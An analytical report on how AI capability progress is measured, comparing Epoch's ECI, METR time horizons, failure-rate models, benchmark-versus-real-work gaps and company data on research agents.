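Mertens and colleagues found that larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and that this lead shrank as tasks got longer. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Two developers could therefore reach the same average success rate, one by adding parameters and the other by improving methods, with models that are good at different tasks.

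Effective compute doesn't solve the problem, because its efficiency multiplier depends on which test is used to measure it. Better training data might double the multiplier on a programming test and leave it unchanged on an image test.

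## Whether equal steps on a scale mean equal progress

A measure can rank models correctly and still mislead about the distances between them. Progress looks steady on the ECI, where the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. It seems to be speeding up when measured by time horizons, which have doubled every few months, even though both measures cover many of the same models over the same years.

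Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the two charts essentially differ only in their vertical axes, and that the data can't show which axis has the right spacing.

### One trend, two axes

METR's formula uses the logarithm of task length, so a fixed gain in ability multiplies the horizon instead of adding to it. Lewis compared horizons with a much simpler measure, the share of METR's tasks that each model completes. This share rises over time in roughly straight lines, as the ECI does, and each extra six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The close match is unsurprising because every model attempts the same tasks, so a count of successes contains nearly all the information that the logistic fit uses.

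The ECI gives a similar result. Epoch roughly equates five points with a doubling, so 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one about every 130 days. METR's own estimates for recent years range from 89 to 131 days. One reader said in a reply to the forum copy of the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that they were "pretty certain" the two measures express the same thing in different units.

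The measured size of a step depends on the choice of axis. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes.

| Step | Minutes added | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 426 | 1.3 |

If capability were proportional to the time horizon in minutes, a single update to one company's model would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first neural networks to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings of the time horizon, the same update is a tenth of the progress since GPT-2.

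Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, its interval is very wide, and on the 80% horizon its gain was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But exponential growth always produces such comparisons. On a curve that doubles every six months, the latest seven months at any date add more than all earlier history. Counting in minutes also makes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Discounting the horizons because real work is messier doesn't change the ratio. If every horizon were a tenth as long, Opus 4.6 would have added 42.6 minutes to 29.3.

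This is a strong argument against using minutes as units of capability, but it does not affect METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially.

Lewis also suggests why task length might grow so much faster than ability. The time people need seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult who knows the multiplication tables can immediately answer a question that a child has to work out, but might need weeks with a textbook to answer one exam question for mathematics doctoral students. The times differ by a factor of thousands, but few people would say the abilities differ that much. Studies of how long people take over test questions find a similar pattern, and METR's contractors took many times as long as the staff who knew the code. On this view, the exponential growth comes from how people's task times increase with difficulty, and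 the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability. Lewis doesn't treat this as settled, because ability may really grow exponentially while our intuitions compress the differences, much as our eyes and ears compress differences in brightness and loudness.

### Where the ECI gets its spacing

Epoch intends equal steps on the ECI to be equally impressive, but the spacing comes from the logistic curve, on which a rise in a benchmark score from 50% to 73% equals one from 88% to 95%. A straight line from 0% to 100% would make the first rise more than three times as large as the second. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and Lewis points out that it fitted their data as well as the logistic curve did (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The benchmark scores therefore can't show which spacing is right.

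In practice, this choice affects small gaps more than the overall trend. Lewis replaced every ECI score with the model's rank, which discards the distances between models, and the ranks still had a correlation of about 0.97 with the scores. That is some reassurance about the broad shape of the chart, but not about the speed of progress. Ranks are a poor measure of speed because a developer that split one big improvement into 100 small releases would seem to have moved 100 times as far.

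Lewis's more serious objection is to the assumption that the curve relating ability to score has the same shape for every benchmark. Epoch can shift or stretch each curve but not bend it. It isn't obvious why chess puzzles, science questions and programming jobs should all have curves of the same shape. If the curves for harder benchmarks bend differently from those for easier ones, the same scores could come from ability improving at an increasing or a decreasing rate. Without the assumption, the scores can only be used to rank the models.

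Ho and colleagues estimated that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had the opposite impression. They suggested that they had too few scores for the older models, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had dulled people's sense of the change. Lewis argues that the modelling assumptions produced the distances between models, so there is no reason to expect those distances to match anyone's impressions.

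Lewis's conclusion still allows us to infer more from the ECI than a ranking. People can often tell that one gap is much larger than another without knowing how many times larger, and Lewis accepts that capability is probably closer to linear in the ECI than in an absurd transformation of it, such as its 250th power. The ten points between o1-mini and o3 very likely represent more progress than the three between o3 and GPT-5, but it doesn't follow that they represent three times as much.

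### Ten times longer, but not always ten times harder

If the logarithm of the horizon is the better axis, each doubling should be about as difficult as the last. METR's curve assumes this. Nguyen and Fithian tested it on 228 METR tasks and 26 models by replacing METR's straight line with a flexible curve:

logit(*p*) = α − β · *f*(log<sub>2</sub>(*t*))

Here α is a model's ability, β is a slope that all the models share, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function *f* is a spline, a curve that can bend but here cannot fall as tasks get longer. METR had previously tried a separate spline for each model. Nguyen and Fithian use a single spline for all 26 models, so every model's results help determine the curve's shape.

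They also fitted a fuller version in which each task's difficulty can lie above or below the curve, and related tasks tend to be hard or easy together. This version allows for the fact that a model's repeated runs on the same task usually agree. If runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are on average hardly any harder for models. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step. Suppose, for illustration, that a 3-minute task has a difficulty of 10, a 30-minute task 11 and a 5-hour task 15. The first tenfold increase would then require one extra unit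 of ability, and the second would require four.

To check that the bend wasn't an accident of fitting, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They judged the predictions on 12 measures, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both of their flexible versions beat the straight line on all 12. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance. The straight and flexible versions nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding affects how to read the progress of the GPT-4 era more than the latest results.

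Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the abilities, α, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show ability on its tasks better than it shows task length. This fits Lewis's reading of the horizon as a test score expressed in minutes, although the spacing of the abilities still depends on a logistic curve.

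The fit doesn't use release dates, so it isn't evidence against the exponential growth. But nobody knows whether the straight line continues for tasks longer than 30 hours. There could be another flat stretch, where horizons would rise quickly with little real improvement, or a steep one, where real improvement would barely raise them.

### A constant chance of failure

A theory of why models fail on longer tasks could give each doubling a fixed meaning. Toby Ord proposed a very simple one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, however far it has already got. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* minutes is then

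*S*(*t*) = e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

where λ is the failure rate. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon is the model's half-life. The 80% horizon follows in three steps.

1. At the 50% horizon, e<sup>−λ*T*<sub>50</sub></sup> = 0.5, so *T*<sub>50</sub> = −ln(0.5) / λ.
2. At the 80% horizon, e<sup>−λ*T*<sub>80</sub></sup> = 0.8, so *T*<sub>80</sub> = −ln(0.8) / λ.
3. Dividing one by the other removes λ: *T*<sub>80</sub> / *T*<sub>50</sub> = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.322.

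The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model. As a check, a model that succeeds on one task 80% of the time succeeds on three in a row about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

In METR's logistic fit, the ratio is 2<sup>−1.39/β</sup>, or 0.20 when β is 0.6. The table compares the two curves for a model with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
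|---|---|---|
| 99% | 56 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 21 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 50% | 64 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 25% | 2 hours 8 minutes | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours 33 minutes | 13 hours 30 minutes |

Ord's model explains why an AI with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. It also gives every doubling of the horizon the same meaning, a halving of the failure rate. That would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace.

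Kwa and colleagues measured a wider gap, however, of four to six times rather than three. Ord first attributed the difference to noise. Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup>), where *s* sets the time scale and a *k* below 1 means that the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). METR's logistic curve fits slightly better, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter, and Ord considers horizons at that level deeply uncertain.

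Ord may have conceded too much. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves can't reveal how the risk of failure changes during a task, because tasks also differ from one another. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 10 hours. As task length goes from zero to 10 minutes, the average success rate drops from 100% to 74%. Between 60 and 70 minutes it drops by less than one point, because models already fail nearly all the tasks with the 10-minute half-life. The overall curve makes the risk appear to decline during a task, even though it is constant within each one.

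Zhao derives a simple check for the logistic curve. If a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a constant risk of failure on every task, but also with a risk that rises as the task goes on. Most of the models METR measured meet this condition, so a constant risk is possible, but the data don't establish it.

Zhao's experiments raise a different problem for the half-life. Zhao gave two open models tasks that a program could check step by step. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seem to have caused the largest part of the drop, so the result may not carry over to ordinary software work. But if the first hour of a long task can be harder than a task that lasts only an hour, doubling a task's length can raise the failure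 rate per hour as well as add hours, so a doubling of the horizon doesn't simply mean that the failure rate has halved.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Any claim that progress sped up assumes that equal steps on the scale mean equal progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI considers the two results consistent.

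Both ECI and time horizons show progress accelerating, but the size of the acceleration differs. If an ECI point always corresponded to the same fraction of a doubling in time horizon, both measures would have accelerated by the same proportion. Epoch warns that ECI scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, which may account for some of the difference.

Lewis suspects that a change in the tests explains at least part of the acceleration in both measures. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many benchmarks that suit them because they test mathematics, programming and reasoning in several steps. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so a given gain in ability raises their scores more. METR's tasks also change in kind as they get harder. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions that take seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks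 made up of many actions. If a model's reliability on single actions rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 in a row rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement would therefore seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and the trend in METR's scores does bend at about 25%.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to early data on four measures, and tested how well each predicted later results. Three of the measures, the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.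 The broad result held when Epoch interpolated between record-setting models, so more frequent releases can't explain it.

That check doesn't rule out a change in the tests. The ECI equation partly rules it out by giving each benchmark its own slope. Steeper benchmarks alone shouldn't create a false acceleration in the ECI, unless the curves also have different shapes or the newer tests favour a different skill. METR's curve is more likely to be affected, because it uses one slope for a model's short and long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve also has a single slope, so it doesn't settle the question. Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive" and notes that the ECI may have allowed for the steeper benchmarks correctly. Very easy and very hard benchmarks could also have shallow slopes simply because most models score near 0% or 100% on them.

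Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML, slightly supports Lewis. This set of unusual machine learning problems is one benchmark throughout, and a single straight line fitted its results best. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into task lengths.

| Period | Horizon at start and end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to June 2024 | 24 minutes to 1.9 hours | 5.3 months |
| June 2024 to February 2026 | 1.9 to 37.7 hours | 4.6 months |

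The intervals on these horizons are so wide that this hardly counts as a change of pace. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break. WeirdML also allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

A direct test would recalculate the ECI using only benchmarks older than the models they score. Lewis chose not to refit it separately on older and newer benchmarks, because the data are thin and failing to find a trend would prove little. An acceleration on mathematics and programming seems likely, because three measures show it and developers were training their models on those kinds of problems. Its size is much less certain. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon also adds less support than it seems to, because both measures may have shifted towards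 reasoning tasks at the same time.

### Does compute escape the problem?

FLOP counts have a true zero and equal steps, but equal steps in compute may not produce equal steps in capability. The next table shows the effect of compute on loss, from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, and on MMLU-Pro scores, from Mertens and colleagues' estimate. The two columns of results have different starting points and describe different models.

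| Training compute | Avoidable loss | Log-odds of a correct answer | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 0.13 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 0.09 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 100 times as much | 0.065 | 1.58 | 83% |

The second tenfold increase in compute achieves as much as the first when measured in log-odds, but less when measured in avoidable loss or percentage points. We can't tell from the FLOP count which of these scales measures progress.

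Effective compute has the same limitation. Lewis points out that making training methods ten times as efficient doesn't make a model trained with the same compute ten times as capable. Loss is like reaction time in people, which has a proper unit and correlates somewhat with intelligence, but nobody thinks halving it makes a person twice as intelligent.

Chess ratings come closer to solving the problem, because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. The formula behind them can give each player a strength, and doubling that strength doubles the player's odds of beating any opponent. Researchers can calculate similar strengths for AI models from programming contests. But a model that beats another 999 times in 1,000 might be only slightly better at programming and very consistent, even though its calculated strength is 999 times as high.

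Measuring temperature once posed the same difficulty. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers made with them disagreed between fixed points such as freezing and boiling. Physicists eventually found a theory that connected the readings to a deeper quantity. Lewis thinks scaling laws might one day lead to something similar for AI, but the present measures differ far more than the two thermometers did. One rises in a straight line while another rises exponentially, and AI has few fixed points to check them against.

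### Would money do better?

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad. What a customer will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to that customer, though not how much more capable the model is. It is also easier to see why a doubling of unemployment would matter than why an ECI of 300 would. And if employers pay for labour by the hour, doubling the length of the tasks a model can do might come close to doubling its value, in which case exponential growth in task length would mean roughly exponential growth in economic value.

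Value doesn't rise in fixed steps with ability, so the same ten-point gain on an index could be worth nothing in one market and billions in another. An autopilot is worthless until it almost never fails, so nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent of reliability. A system that makes a scientific breakthrough on one attempt in a hundred could already be enormously valuable, and further improvements in its success rate might add less.

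Competition distorts prices further. The best footballers can earn many times as much as ordinary professionals, even though they don't run ten times as fast, because the winners take most of the rewards. A slightly better AI model could likewise take most of a rival's customers. Revenue can also lag behind capability while people learn to use a new tool, or run ahead of it when investors subsidise low prices. Another reply to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* praises revenue as a measure but notes that, on the current trend, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

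Money is therefore a good unit for measuring what AI is worth, but not how fast models are improving. For many decisions, neither is the right question, and Lewis advises asking a narrower one and using the evidence relevant to it. For example, an insurer worried about AI and cybercrime would learn more from the number of attacks and the cost of claims than from another ten-point rise on a general index.

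## Whether measured capability carries over to real work

METR's time horizons, and many of the scores behind the ECI, come from tasks that a computer can grade. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that results on such tasks are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers, because ordinary work is much messier. METR partly agrees, calling its own tasks "cleaner" than most paid work. The dispute is about how much less models can do on real work, and whether they improve more slowly there.

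### What the tasks leave out

Witkin starts from five differences that METR listed in its original paper.

- A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended answers or value judgments.
- No task involves cooperating or competing with others.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them.

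METR divided these differences into 16 factors and gave a messiness score to every task that takes people at least a minute. On the messier half of these tasks, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, and a low success rate doesn't show that improvement is slow. A commenter on the essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* points out that the trend was similar on messier and cleaner tasks. An earlier comment notes that METR has no very messy tasks, so the trend on much messier jobs could still be different.

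The essay gives a reason to expect a gap between benchmark results and real work. To write an automatic test for a problem, someone must first know exactly what a solution would look like. Such problems tend to be closer to what people already know, although some famous open problems in mathematics are exceptions. Developers can also train models on the criteria these tests use. If they train mostly on work that a program can check, models could keep improving faster on benchmarks than on other work.

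Witkin also thinks METR's human times are too long. The people METR timed earned $50 to $100 an hour, so slow work paid more, and only the fastest person on each task received a bonus for speed. The incentive to work slowly may be weaker than Witkin suggests, because with about three people per task, each had roughly a one-in-three chance of a bonus equal to the full hourly rate for the average completion time. METR's recordings of 50 attempts are better evidence that the times are too long. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

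A common reply is that inflated times would shift every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors probably aren't uniform, because a specialist might save far more time on a long task than on a short one. Suppose specialists did the 30-hour tasks ten times faster and the one-minute tasks no faster, with a smooth change in between. The range from one minute to 30 hours would shrink from 10.8 doublings to 7.5. Growth would still be exponential, but a doubling time of seven months would become about ten.

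### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench accepts a change to a program if it passes a set of tests. METR compared these results with the judgment of people who maintain software projects. The maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed, citing code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). At that rate, a model that passes the tests on 60% of problems would produce acceptable code on about 30%.

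Half is a high rejection rate, but maintainers also reject changes from human contributors, and they often ask for a revision instead of abandoning the work. The figure measures how often a model's first attempt is good enough to use, before the model has had a chance to respond to comments. Elsewhere, METR similarly found that performance dropped substantially when it judged work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

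How maintainers' rejections affect time horizons depends on whether code quality improves along with test results. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing changes, even a model that passed every test would succeed only half the time, and its 50% horizon for acceptable code would never grow. If quality improves too, that horizon will rise. We can't tell which case holds from a single rejection rate.

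### Timing developers at work

A more direct test is to measure how long people take to do their own work with and without AI. METR did this in a 2025 randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the AI models of early 2025 slowed them down by 19%, so work that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it.

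At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. The two results are compatible because METR measures task length by how long people new to a project take, and people who know the code can be many times faster. For them, an "hour-long" task may take only a few minutes, less time than explaining it to a model and checking the answer.

METR's follow-up found the opposite. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, says that newer models speed developers up materially. But METR now considers the method unreliable, partly because some developers refused to take part, or withheld particular tasks, when they expected AI to help.

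Leaving tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. For example, a developer might have ten two-hour tasks, five of which would take half as long with AI. Using AI on all ten would cut the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining six take 11 hours with AI instead of 12, and the measured saving is only about 8%.

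Many developers also run several agents at once. Someone who finishes three tasks in parallel over two hours has taken two hours on each, so time per task could show no gain even though output has tripled. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each one an AI. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

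Because everyone does the same task, nobody can hold back the work that AI would help with most. The pilot therefore gives fairly direct evidence that a newer model made people more productive, but it doesn't show how either model compares with no AI. The outcome was running time, which is as easy to measure as any benchmark score, so work without a clear measure of success could give a different result.

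### Work that calls for judgment

A researcher's job includes deciding what to measure and which results to trust. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on (METR, 2026).

In one of two tests of judgment in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff didn't consider a single design useful, but newer models such as Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can be competent without being something METR would use.

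In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a dataset of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), as one of five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 in September (METR 2026). LMCA contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Such arguments have no agreed answer key, so a result depends on whose ratings count as correct.

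In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, says he thinks critics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, and expects that gap to close soon. He argues that the usual training methods still work on such tasks but take longer, and that models carry over some of what they learn from tasks that are easier to check. But he allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

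The November results support Todd's view of the direction of progress but can't establish its speed. Moving from clearly below a bar to slightly above it is progress, but the steps between those labels aren't equal, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

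AI companies can also look at how their own staff's requests to AI agents turn out. OpenAI has published two reports on this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from the later one, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

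Agents' success varied greatly across the parts of a researcher's job. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but at only 25% of requests to write code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in ability. If half of all requests were for monitoring and half for serving code, the success rates above would give an overall rate of 52%. If researchers then came to trust the agents more and made serving code 70% of their requests, the overall rate would fall to 41%, even though no model had become worse. A shift towards easier requests would raise the rate.

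Success rates also depend on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Some of these tasks may have needed only a short correction, but none would count under a definition that excludes human help. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the cases the classifier couldn't decide. If most of those cases were failures, the September success rates are too high.

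Other signs suggest that the agents are useful despite their failures. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. Attendance fell at office hours run by several teams that helped colleagues troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them. EconoTimes adds that the median researcher, asked hypothetically in a survey, would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. The fall in attendance is stronger evidence than the survey because it reflects what people did.

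Research as a whole hasn't necessarily sped up by the same amount. OpenAI expects that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do will take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. High-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote.

### Where the ratios of 33 and 41 come from

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares figures from OpenAI and from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the time horizons that benchmark scores seem to imply. Naam concludes from a three-step calculation that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do.

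1. Take the ECI score of the model a company used and convert it into an 80% time horizon of the kind METR reports.
2. Estimate from the company's records how long a task can be before the success rate drops below 80%.
3. Divide the first horizon by the second.

Naam repeats the calculation with two other horizons in the first step. One comes from AI 2027, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI progresses extremely fast. The other is an estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026.

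| Horizon in the first step | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI score of a matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from ECI scores at the frontier, 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The frontier horizon is 26.7 hours, or about 1,600 minutes. Dividing by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing by 177 gives about 9 minutes for Google. If the top row is based on the same internal horizons, the matching models had converted horizons of about 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

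METR didn't measure any of these long horizons. A conversion from the ECI assumes that the past relationship between the ECI and time horizons still holds for much stronger models, and AI 2027 is a forecast. METR's highest measured horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% success, while Naam's 26.7 hours is for 80% success. In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The same ratio would put METR's 80% horizon at about 4.5 to 7 hours, which is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 30 to 45 times Google's 9 minutes.

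A gap of about 30 therefore doesn't depend on the ECI conversion, although this estimate uses an old rule of thumb and models that may not match. The ratios of 133 and 177 do depend on the conversion, and they compare the best models anywhere with the models that two companies were using.

### How far 80% is from the data

The internal horizons are also estimates. They can be roughly calculated from the success rates in OpenAI's two task-length bands by assuming that a typical task takes about 2.8 hours in one band and 5.7 hours in the other, then fitting METR's logistic curve through both rates.

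| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October, 16 minutes, is close to Naam's 12. But both success rates are far below 80%, so the estimate relies on extrapolating the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. Results for shorter tasks would make the estimate much more reliable.

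Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. In the rough calculation, the 80% horizon also rose slowly, by about 30% in seven months. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR measured on its own tasks, but faster than METR's original figure of seven months.

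Success rates inside OpenAI are rising quickly, and the strongest evidence for a widening gap comes from a level of reliability at which horizons are hard to estimate. At 50% success, METR's best horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's, rather than 33 or 133 times.

### Slower progress or a fixed delay

Naam's post lists some objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some internal tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask for a fix to a fault that doesn't exist, or for an experiment that can't work, whereas METR tries to remove broken tasks from its set. If 10% of the requests were impossible, the October 80% horizon for the rest would be about 26 minutes instead of 16, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

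Differences in how people choose and describe tasks could explain more of the gap. METR writes complete instructions in advance. A researcher may send an agent a vague request and expect to clarify it later, so some of the agent's failures without help reflect missing instructions. Witkin could fairly answer that vague instructions are part of real work. A measurement used to decide whether to replace an employee should include them, but they make it harder to measure how fast models are improving unless they stay equally vague over time.

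If the gap stays constant, it delays each ability by a fixed time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. A factor of 41 gives 19 months. Naam's ratios therefore imply nearly the same delay as Todd's "couple of years", although Naam presents the gap as a reason to reject the charts and Todd presents it as little cause for worry.

If capability on real work also improves more slowly than on benchmarks, a forecast that subtracts a fixed 18 months would be further off each year. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months on METR's tasks and every five months inside a company, benchmark horizons would grow tenfold in a year and internal ones about fivefold. The ratio between them would roughly double every year.

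### Data that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from running old and new models on the same sample of real requests. A company could save several hundred requests, including vague ones, with the files and instructions its researchers supplied, and give them to each new model. The mix of work would stay the same, so a higher success rate would reflect better models or better tools for running them.

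People who don't know which model did the work should judge whether they would use the result. The company should count unclear outcomes and report separately how often a person had to step in. It would also need to measure how long the requests take people, because guessed times could hide a change in the slope, and to include enough short tasks to measure an 80% horizon directly. A steady ratio between that horizon and METR's over several releases would support a fixed delay, and a growing ratio would support Naam's view.

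Older requests would become too easy, and some might end up in training data, so the company would have to add new ones and run several models on both the old and new requests. Outsiders would also need results from more than one developer. Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI, and its redactions limit what outsiders can learn from METR's assessment. OpenAI has proposed that all AI companies publish indicators of how much AI speeds up their research. Unless the companies define success and human time in the same way, differences between their results could come from the definitions.

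## How the measures convert into one another

To compare benchmarks with company records, Naam first converted an ECI score into a time horizon. Forecasters often need such conversions, for example to estimate a new model's horizon from its benchmark scores before METR measures it.

Conversions also let researchers test the measures against one another. If compute predicts time horizons, forecasts based on training compute and on METR's chart describe the same process, so slower growth in compute should lead to slower growth in horizons. If it doesn't, one of the assumed links is wrong.

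### From compute to time horizons

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues used two equations to derive such a link. In the first, a model's time horizon *Y* depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* · *C*)

The second describes how research improves efficiency:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> · *E*<sup>λ</sup>

*E* is the compute a company uses for experiments, and λ sets how much running more experiments helps. When β is above zero, the same amount of experimenting yields smaller percentage gains as methods improve, because good ideas get harder to find.

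1. If 1% more effective compute makes the horizon γ% longer, the growth rate of *Y* is γ times the sum of the growth rates of *C* and *A*.
2. Efficiency grows steadily only when extra experiments exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find. At that point, *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*.
3. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate *g*. The growth rate of *Y* is then γ(1 + λ/β) · *g*.

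These are logarithmic growth rates, so slowing from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate. If γ, λ and β stay constant, that slowdown would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to 14.

Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant from the growth of OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons, both of which grew exponentially at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. This is weak evidence on its own, because any other quantity that grew exponentially in those years would fit the horizons equally well.

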